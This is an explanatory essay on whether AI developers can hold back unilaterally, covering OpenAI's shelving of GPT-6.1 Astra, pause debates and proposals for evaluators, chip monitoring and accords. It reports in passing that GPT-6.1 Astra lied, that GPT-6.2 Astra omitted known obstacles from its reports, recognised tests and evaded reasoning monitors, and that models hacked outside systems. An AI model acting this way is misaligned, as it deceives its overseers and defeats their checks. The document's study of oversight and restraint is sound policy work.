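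When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model that was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected rivals to be tempted to take advantage. He rejected the suspicion that OpenAI was only advertising how powerful its models were, partly because investors were already reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

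Competitors released several models around this time:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six days before OpenAI's announcement, and called it "the new leading model" in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Its smaller Sonnet 5.5 appeared within days, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*.
- Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon*, but at first let only a small group of testers use it, mainly for cyber defence. It opened the model to businesses and the public on 13 October.
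- Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

None of these releases looks like a response to OpenAI's decision. Opus 5.5 came out before it. Google could not have built Argon in two days, and the model had already been delayed for months, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Fable 5.2 came out six weeks later, which is enough time to bring a release forward but probably not to train a new frontier model. There is also no clear evidence that rivals became less careful. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far on its main test of behaviour, though this was the company's own test. Companies also made joint pledges in September, which would make it hard to trace any change in their conduct to OpenAI's decision.

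OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at under a third of the cost. OpenAI had said it would build future versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, so it probably did not lose most of what it had spent on training.

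It is less clear whether the delay made the product safer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's own safety report. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become less reliable as models learn to recognise them.

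The decision could still have been worthwhile if GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse than either of them, as Jain's description implies. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI said that some reviewers had missed late improvements. The problems might instead have been a side effect of making an overly persistent model more obedient, but that is speculation.

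### Four differences between the cases

| Case | Lead of the side holding back | Could rivals see the restraint? | Time to regain what it gave up | Could one cheater do decisive harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | Weeks at most | Yes in 1939; in 1942 Flerov inferred it | None, since the authors could publish at any time | Yes, by building the first atomic bomb |
| Hydrogen bomb (advice rejected) | Up to about 3 years | Only the announcement and the absence of tests | About 3 years | Probably not |
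| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Yes, but Soviet officials doubted it | Perhaps a few years | Probably not |
| GPT-2 | About 6 months | Yes | None, since the model was ready | No |
| Early chatbots | Perhaps a year or more | Google's partly, Anthropic's hardly | About 4 months after ChatGPT | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown, at most months | Yes | 7 weeks | Probably not |

A long lead did not make restraint last. Google probably had a longer lead than OpenAI had with GPT-2, and lost it because nobody else had agreed to wait. A short lead may make holding back easier in one respect, because the developer has less to lose. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a few weeks in a market where rivals already sold comparable models.

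Whether rivals could see the restraint seems to have mattered more. When they could not see it or did not believe it, they tended to assume the worst, as the Soviet government did about American biological weapons and OpenAI did about Anthropic's chatbot. Public statements alone did not solve this. Moscow still had doubts after Nixon announced his decision, partly because American intelligence services had been lying to it. Leahy, by contrast, could talk directly to the people who had held GPT-2 back, and he changed his mind, though he also had no product to sell.

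A party that can quickly regain what it gave up risks less by holding back. Google answered ChatGPT in less than four months because it already had LaMDA and people who understood it. An AI company that keeps a finished model unreleased is in the same position. A company that stops training has to make up the missing months, and one that lets its researchers leave may never get those people back. Google had already lost De Freitas and Shazeer by the time it decided to release a chatbot.

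The last column matters most for dangerous AI, but the cases help least with it. American nuclear weapons limited what the Soviet Union could gain by cheating over hydrogen bombs or anthrax. Nobody could do decisive harm with GPT-2. The atomic bomb was the only case in which a single cheater might have gained a decisive advantage, and there Szilard combined secrecy with an effort to build the weapon first. No party in the six cases gave up a decisive capability and trusted its rivals to do the same.

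### What six chosen cases cannot prove

In all five cases where someone actually held back, at least one important rival carried on. Even if these were a random sample, five cases would be too few to show that restraint never works. If rivals stopped in return 45% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of five failures in a row.

These cases are also not a random sample. People remember cases that led to an arms race, a scandal or a famous product. If a company quietly drops a dangerous project and its rivals never start one, people may never hear about it. Choosing other cases would also give a different impression. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised similar cuts eight days later. Gorbachev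 had stopped Soviet nuclear tests alone earlier, in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987.

The cases also don't show which effects came from restraint and which came from everything else that was happening, since each occurred only once. Whoever held back had usually chosen a moment when doing so seemed to require little sacrifice. Nixon gave up weapons that his officials considered nearly useless, and OpenAI shelved a model when it already had another on sale. These cases therefore provide little evidence about a developer that would have to give up its only important product, or a country that believed its survival was at stake.

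## Should a careful developer stop alone?

None of those cases settles what a company should do when it thinks its main product may become catastrophically dangerous. People who work on AI safety argued about this through the autumn of 2026. Nearly all of them would prefer every developer to stop or slow down together, but they disagree about what one careful developer should do while the others carry on.

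### The case for staying in the race

In a June 2026 post about AI systems that build their own successors, Anthropic said that more time would probably be good for the world, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It accepted that it could pause alone immediately, but wrote that this "accomplishes much less", because another developer would become the front-runner and the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing would not begin. If a slowdown only let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe.

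This is a replaceability argument. Other developers are close behind and will soon build whatever the careful company declines to build. Its exit therefore does little to prevent or delay a dangerous system, but it means a new leader will build that system, probably with less care.

A company that stops may also lose its influence over other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one developer's good practices spread because recruits, customers and journalists reward them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

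Safety also costs money and takes time. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that a company can afford extra monitoring and delays only if it has a lead and some market power. He also argues that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

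Amodei has other reasons for rejecting a pause, including the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

### Scott Alexander's "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is widely read by people worried about AI, wrote the most discussed version of this case in "Against SURA" (2026). SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition and summarises his argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander attacks the view that companies that take misalignment seriously must stop even if their rivals continue, that their employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and that countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even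 if others race on. He complains that this view comes with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

He does not oppose pauses in general. His earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of a critic who hears every proposal for a mutual pause as a proposal for a unilateral one. Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. Plan C is for a world in which that fails, and it relies on a late pause among the leading safety-minded companies. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, breaks it into four steps:

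1. The careful companies race now and widen their lead over the careless ones as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become superintelligent and truly dangerous, the careful companies agree to pause. If only one of them is in front, it pauses by itself.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on Plan C, which needs leading companies that worry about misalignment. SURA tells those companies to give up their lead and their most worried employees to leave. Following this advice would sacrifice Plan C to try to improve the odds of Plan A, and Alexander doubts it would improve them.

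He thinks the sacrifice makes sense only under some combination of four assumptions: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; that racing is wrong whatever its results; that racing uses up time that safety research needs; and that resignations could help bring about a pause.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI, thinks Alexander chose an easy target. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause with conditions:

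1. A frontier developer announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps also smaller-scale research on capabilities.
2. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. It offers to adapt the definition later so that others can join.
3. It moves its researchers to alignment work and products instead of dismissing them.
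4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it starts training again.

Much of the replaceability argument doesn't apply to this plan. A company that shuts down releases its researchers and chips to less careful rivals, whereas Irving's company keeps both. It also keeps its customers, at least for a while, but gives up the progress it would have made during the pause.

Irving's company acts first and reconsiders later, whereas Anthropic's June commitment is to slow down once others do. If every developer makes that promise, each can wait forever for the rest.

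Irving argues that a company would be no easier to persuade to accept a conditional pause than an outright one, even though the conditional pause demands less. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how rivals were responding, which companies rarely do. His own plan has the same difficulty. Someone has to decide when the pause has failed, and a company that is losing customers has good reason to decide early. Rivals may also guess this and wait for the pause to end.

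Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes something similar for the United States. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He thinks the country should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

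No frontier developer has tried Irving's full plan, but Anthropic took a small step towards it in late November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company delayed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, for its next system until at least January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic did not stop its research. Lifland puts the training delay at six weeks and estimates it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

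Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this promise to have more effect. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The mathematician Olle Häggström is less impressed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

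### Would stopping ruin the fallback?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with Alexander that nobody should count on Plan A, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that SURA harms Plan C much, because an action can help one plan more than the other and still help both. For example, a well-known researcher who resigns in protest may move public opinion and also frighten the remaining managers into being more careful. Plan C would suffer if every worried person left, but each person decides only whether to leave themselves, and the first few departures may do more good than harm. Different people can also work on different plans. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that SURA could be reasonable even if all four of Alexander's assumptions were false.

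This reply works better for employees than for companies. A large developer has thousands of staff and can lose one without changing much, but only a handful of companies work at the frontier. If one of them leaves, Plan C loses a large share of the companies that could carry it out, and perhaps the only one willing to.

On influence, Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads other companies to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety benefit doesn't justify the added speed. He also notes that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. Influence is therefore a much stronger reason to stay in the industry than to lead it.

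Some critics doubt that Anthropic has used its influence well. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses the company of lobbying against mandatory safety policies and of mostly failing to support SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Amodei says he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI, and he now proposes federal rules that would bind his own company. Samin's accusations and Amodei's defence mostly concern different laws, so both could be accurate.

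### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

Buterin bases his objection to Plan C on the golden rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A company that thinks powerful AI is dangerous, but trusts itself to build it, races to get there first. Its rivals trust themselves too, so they also race, and each company treats the others' speed as a reason to go faster. Buterin says Alexander's careful plan is much gentler in tone than the openly nationalist talk of some American technologists, but amounts to the same thing in practice.

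The industry's history fits his account rather well, since people who worried about the leading developer have twice founded a competitor. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI alone. In 2021 several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, partly to put more emphasis on safety.

Buterin's argument mainly shows that a company's confidence in itself is poor evidence that it is safer, because its rivals have the same confidence. One company may still be safer than the others, and outsiders can look for evidence in its tests, its incidents and how it treats critics.

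Alexander answered with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He agrees that companies should try to bargain, but does not think that people should press the better side to surrender if bargaining fails. He thinks war is evil, but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms or good people to desert its army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but would not ask one country to give up all its weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

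Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thinks these comparisons leave out what is distinctive about AI. In one of his own comparisons, Mexican drug cartels are building an army to overthrow the government. A group of citizens responds by building another army. They plan to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

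The two sets of analogies differ in two ways. First, Ukraine's army does not threaten to destroy Ukraine by fighting, whereas a careful company's AI might cause the disaster the company fears. Second, Mexico has a government that could stop both armies. Pace's picture seems closer on this point for American companies, since the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Alexander's is closer for a race between the United States and China, because no one has authority over both countries.

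### Will there be a lead to spend?

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) is a long critique whose pseudonymous writer infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is following a version of Plan C. On this reading, Anthropic will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to do alignment research while it is still ahead, and then use a much stronger AI for a "pivotal act" that ends the danger from everyone else. Amodei denies part of this, writing that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

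CA23 grants that the strategy is one of very few that anyone has worked out in full, that Anthropic's commercial success gives it political influence, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use when it needs it.

That would be far too little by most estimates of what alignment needs. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he expected coordinated pacing to provide it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A group of companies could pause for longer than one company, because the pause would end only when someone outside the group caught up. If all the leading American developers joined, they would have about four to seven months, based on current estimates of how far Chinese models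 trail. So even the late pause in Plan C mostly requires coordination, and fierce competitors could find it hard to agree at the most valuable moment of the race.

Defenders of a late pause reply that a month of pausing later may be more useful than a month of pausing now. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment researchers achieved little before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 because they had no general AI system to study. Amodei makes a similar point about calls for a pause in 2023, writing that studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models, which weakens the case for delaying a pause any longer.

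A company that plans to stop late must also recognise the right moment. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes progress on safety from the ability to judge risk and the ability to hold back. A late pause needs all three. A developer with bad risk estimates could miss the point at which it meant to stop.

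Katja Grace thinks people who fear AI gave up too early on slowing its development. In 2022 she pointed out that they readily discussed enormous technical projects to make superintelligence safe, but assumed nobody could persuade developers to go slower. Yet societies had held back plenty of valuable research for safety or ethical reasons, including some kinds of genetic engineering. If she is right, few people had seriously tested the prediction that someone else would build it anyway.

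In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) adds that stopping dangerous AI too little would be vastly worse than stopping AI too much. She also thinks a world that stopped would be very likely to start again, since nobody would forget such a valuable technology. She compares people who worry about a permanent halt to a man on fire who refuses water in case he can never get warm again. Her comparison of the stakes is persuasive when a government can stop everyone. It applies less to one company, whose exit might leave total progress almost unchanged. But her point about restarting supports Irving, because a company that pauses for a few months can resume.

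### What would reverse the answer?

A small calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. The numbers are invented, and "risk" means the chance of a catastrophe.

- If the careful company stays, it has a 40% chance (*q*) of building the first dangerously capable AI.
- The risk is 10% (*a*) if the careful company builds it first, and 25% (*b*) if a rival does.
- If the careful company stops, there is a 10% chance (*r*) that rivals or governments respond with a general pause, which cuts the risk to 5% (*m*).

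The company's good influence on its rivals and the pressure it puts on them are assumed to cancel out. The total risk is then

staying: *b* − *q*(*b* − *a*) = 25% − 0.4 × 15% = 19%

stopping: *b* − *r*(*b* − *m*) = 25% − 0.1 × 20% = 23%.

Stopping is safer only when *r*(*b* − *m*) is larger than *q*(*b* − *a*). The left side is the chance that others respond, multiplied by how much a general pause would help. The right side is the company's chance of being first, multiplied by how much safer it is than its rivals. With these numbers, the company should not stop. Each row below changes only one premise.

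| Premise changed | Risk if it stays | Risk if it stops | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 23% | Stay |
| Nobody will respond | 19% | 25% | Stay |
| The chance of a response is 35% | 19% | 18% | Stop |
| The company has only a 10% chance of being first | 23.5% | 23% | Stop |
| It has no lead to spend, so its own AI carries a 22% risk | 23.8% | 23% | Stop |
| Rivals hurry less once it has gone, so their risk falls to 20% | 19% | 18.5% | Stop |
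| Alignment is very hard, so the risks are 80% and 90% | 86% | 81.5% | Stop |

The last row shows why people who think alignment is nearly hopeless tend to favour stopping. They think the careful company's extra care achieves little, so even a small chance of a general pause is worth more. The formula also covers Buterin's objection. If the company is wrong about its own virtue and is no safer than its rivals, *a* equals *b*, and any chance of a response makes stopping the safer choice.

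Irving's conditional pause comes out better than either staying or stopping for good. Suppose nobody responds and the company resumes after a few months, with its chance of being first down from 40% to 35%. The total risk is

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × (25% − 0.35 × 15%) ≈ 18.3%,

slightly below the 19% from staying. This holds as long as the chance of a response is above about 5%. Rivals who expect the company to give up soon might well make it lower than that, so the company would have to pause long enough for others to take it seriously.

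Most of these quantities are very hard to estimate. In the race models, whether rivals hurry less depends on who leaves, and there are too few historical cases to estimate *r*. A gap of four percentage points is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

### Can good consequences excuse it?

Some critics reject this calculation because even its better option accepts a 19% chance of catastrophe. They hold that exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent is wrong in itself, and that a company does this when it builds an AI that might kill everyone. In their view, the company can't excuse itself by saying that a rival would impose the same risk, just as a getaway driver can't excuse himself by saying that the gang would have found another driver. They conclude that the company must stop, whatever happens next. Philosophers call this reasoning deontological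 because it judges acts by rules and duties as well as by their results.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought that any theory that makes this answer obvious leaves out something about a person's responsibility for what he himself does, though he did not insist that the answer was wrong.

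A defender of staying can reply that the careful company lowers the risk to the people it endangers. If they understood the choice, they might want it to stay, as an unconscious patient would presumably want a surgeon to attempt a dangerous operation that offered the best chance of survival. But the company relies largely on its own opinion of itself, while a surgeon relies on evidence that other doctors can check. The company also stands to make a fortune, while a surgeon usually has no ownership stake in the hospital. And governments could ask the public what it wants, which a surgeon cannot do with an unconscious patient.

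Mowshowitz takes a position between these views. He says he is not a deontologist but finds the charge against the builders hard to dismiss. He thinks anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. A large, proven reduction in the total risk might be such a reason, but a four-point advantage based on the company's own guess about how much safer it is than its rivals would not be.

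## What could make restraint last among rivals?

A developer would find it much easier to hold back if it could count on its rivals to do the same. That depends on what the rivals have promised, whether anyone would notice if they cheated, and what consequences they would face if caught. By December 2026, American developers had written policies, signed statements and let in some outside evaluators, but no US law or treaty limited how fast they could improve their models.

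### Policies that make an exception for rivals

A company's own safety policy is the weakest arrangement because the company can rewrite it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

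A threat to match a rival's behaviour can support restraint. In repeated games, players often cooperate because each expects the other to retaliate if betrayed. But the threat works only if the rival loses something when OpenAI loosens its safeguards, and a careless competitor may not mind. If every company adopted a clause like OpenAI's, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard. The others could loosen their safeguards whenever it did, while each stayed slightly more careful.

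In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

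Each company decides for itself whether its exceptions apply. An employee might expose a company that cheated, and a regulator could treat a broken public promise as deception of customers. Investors could also sue Anthropic over misleading statements, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. But a company that changes its policy before doing something the old one ruled out has probably not deceived anyone.

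### Two public statements

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of AI companies, eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have far more say than most employees over how fast their companies move. The statement says competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks for government help but doesn't commit the signatories to anything.

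John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped signing would establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge can be decisive in a stag hunt, but it makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

In September the chief executives went further. On the 11th, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. The next morning, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that AI was already speeding up AI research. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Training could continue under his proposal, but he asked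 developers to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed the essay by that evening. Their endorsements did not specify a rate, a date or a model to hold back, so nobody could have said what would count as breaking them. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the call was an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to control.

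### Did anyone slow down?

Model releases did not become less frequent after the September pledges. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, GPT-5.6 around the end of June and GPT-6 Astra in early September, roughly ten weeks apart on average. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about ten weeks later. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned would have quickened that pace, so shelving it kept OpenAI at its earlier rate. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

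Capabilities kept growing as well. The best score on Epoch AI's general index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra held the record in September with 169, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. Five points in about two months is roughly twice the earlier rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models also suggests faster growth, but one new record is weak evidence of a trend.

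These models were probably far along when the chief executives spoke, so decisions about later ones are a better test of whether they meant it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this. But a shortage of computing power may also have given OpenAI a reason to go slowly. According to Siddiqui, the shortage was so severe in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

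Anthropic used its training delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. Staff are scarce at these companies, so reassigning them is a meaningful step. But Amodei calls the company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

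Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help improve later ones, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Over the six generations of models in Häggström's example, the longer waits would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day waits that Anthropic has so far been willing to adopt alone would add up to 12 weeks, less than a quarter of that time.

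In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the stock market discourages companies from restraint even if their leaders are sincere about it. AI shares fell in the week after the September pledges. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei described the training delay and the 14-day wait, so investors may tolerate a short slowdown.

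### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders cannot check most of these promises. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell whether it is using a ten-day-old model for forbidden research, and in the race models, pacing is fragile when rivals can advance in secret. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside every frontier company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. If they could see which programs ran on the company's computers, they could probably detect a breach of the 14-day wait within days.

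Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei. Altman said that OpenAI would follow.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf doubts that the scheme can work without legal backing. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also expects money to erode the evaluators' independence. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers they sit beside, he thinks they will eventually apply for engineering jobs, and if they earn the same, they will depend on people with a stake in the company. As a warning, he cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

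METR has shown some independence by publicly questioning whether Anthropic's models were still below the company's own warning threshold. But Anthropic could redact METR's findings, and a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can send them away. Cheating therefore risks bad publicity, and expelling the evaluators risks suspicion that the company is about to cheat. Evaluators at Anthropic may help rivals trust it, but Anthropic still has to guess what its rivals are doing.

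### Monitoring computing power

Inspectors could also watch the chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind. It has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a log that explains how it produced those weights. Inspectors choose chips at random and repeat short stretches of the training to check the log.
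3. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors do not know about.

Random checks can detect cheating with few inspections. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 1% of them to train a forbidden model. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 misused chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips used for cheating, and hardly at all on the total number.

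The method cannot detect unregistered chips, and it works better for limits on training than on use. For example, a company that broke a 14-day wait would be running a finished model on permitted chips, and the amount of computing would look normal. Manufacturers would also have to build secure recording features into their chips, and rivals would have to trust those features.

### The White House Accord

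On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
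2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This is more specific than the earlier statements because it names who should check whom. The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard those warnings directly might have acted on them.

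But none of the four layers limits how fast capabilities grow, so a company could follow all of them and still race. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The signatories left open the possibility of later laws, and Amodei called the accord only "a start".

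### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products could look like one. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

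Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both may be right. A company can always slow down by itself, and competitors can usually agree on common safety tests with less legal risk than on the shared timetable that pacing would require.

The government could fairly easily remove the antitrust obstacle to rivals slowing down together. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Neither option requires writing a full set of AI laws first.

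### A law that could stop a training run

Amodei's November essay outlines such a set of laws, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) summarises most of it:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and not only when they released it.
- Government agencies, or outside testers that they license, would test the models and could block a release or an internal training run.
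- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- An agency would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving their models. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, thinks the second and fifth points together come close to a licence to train. A company that cheated could lose the right to build its next model, a far heavier penalty than bad publicity. The weak point is measurement, because an agency would have to rely on tests, and newer models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

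Hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Parekh points out that the plan includes no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. It would also be hard to judge how far a model had surpassed people when it is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others.

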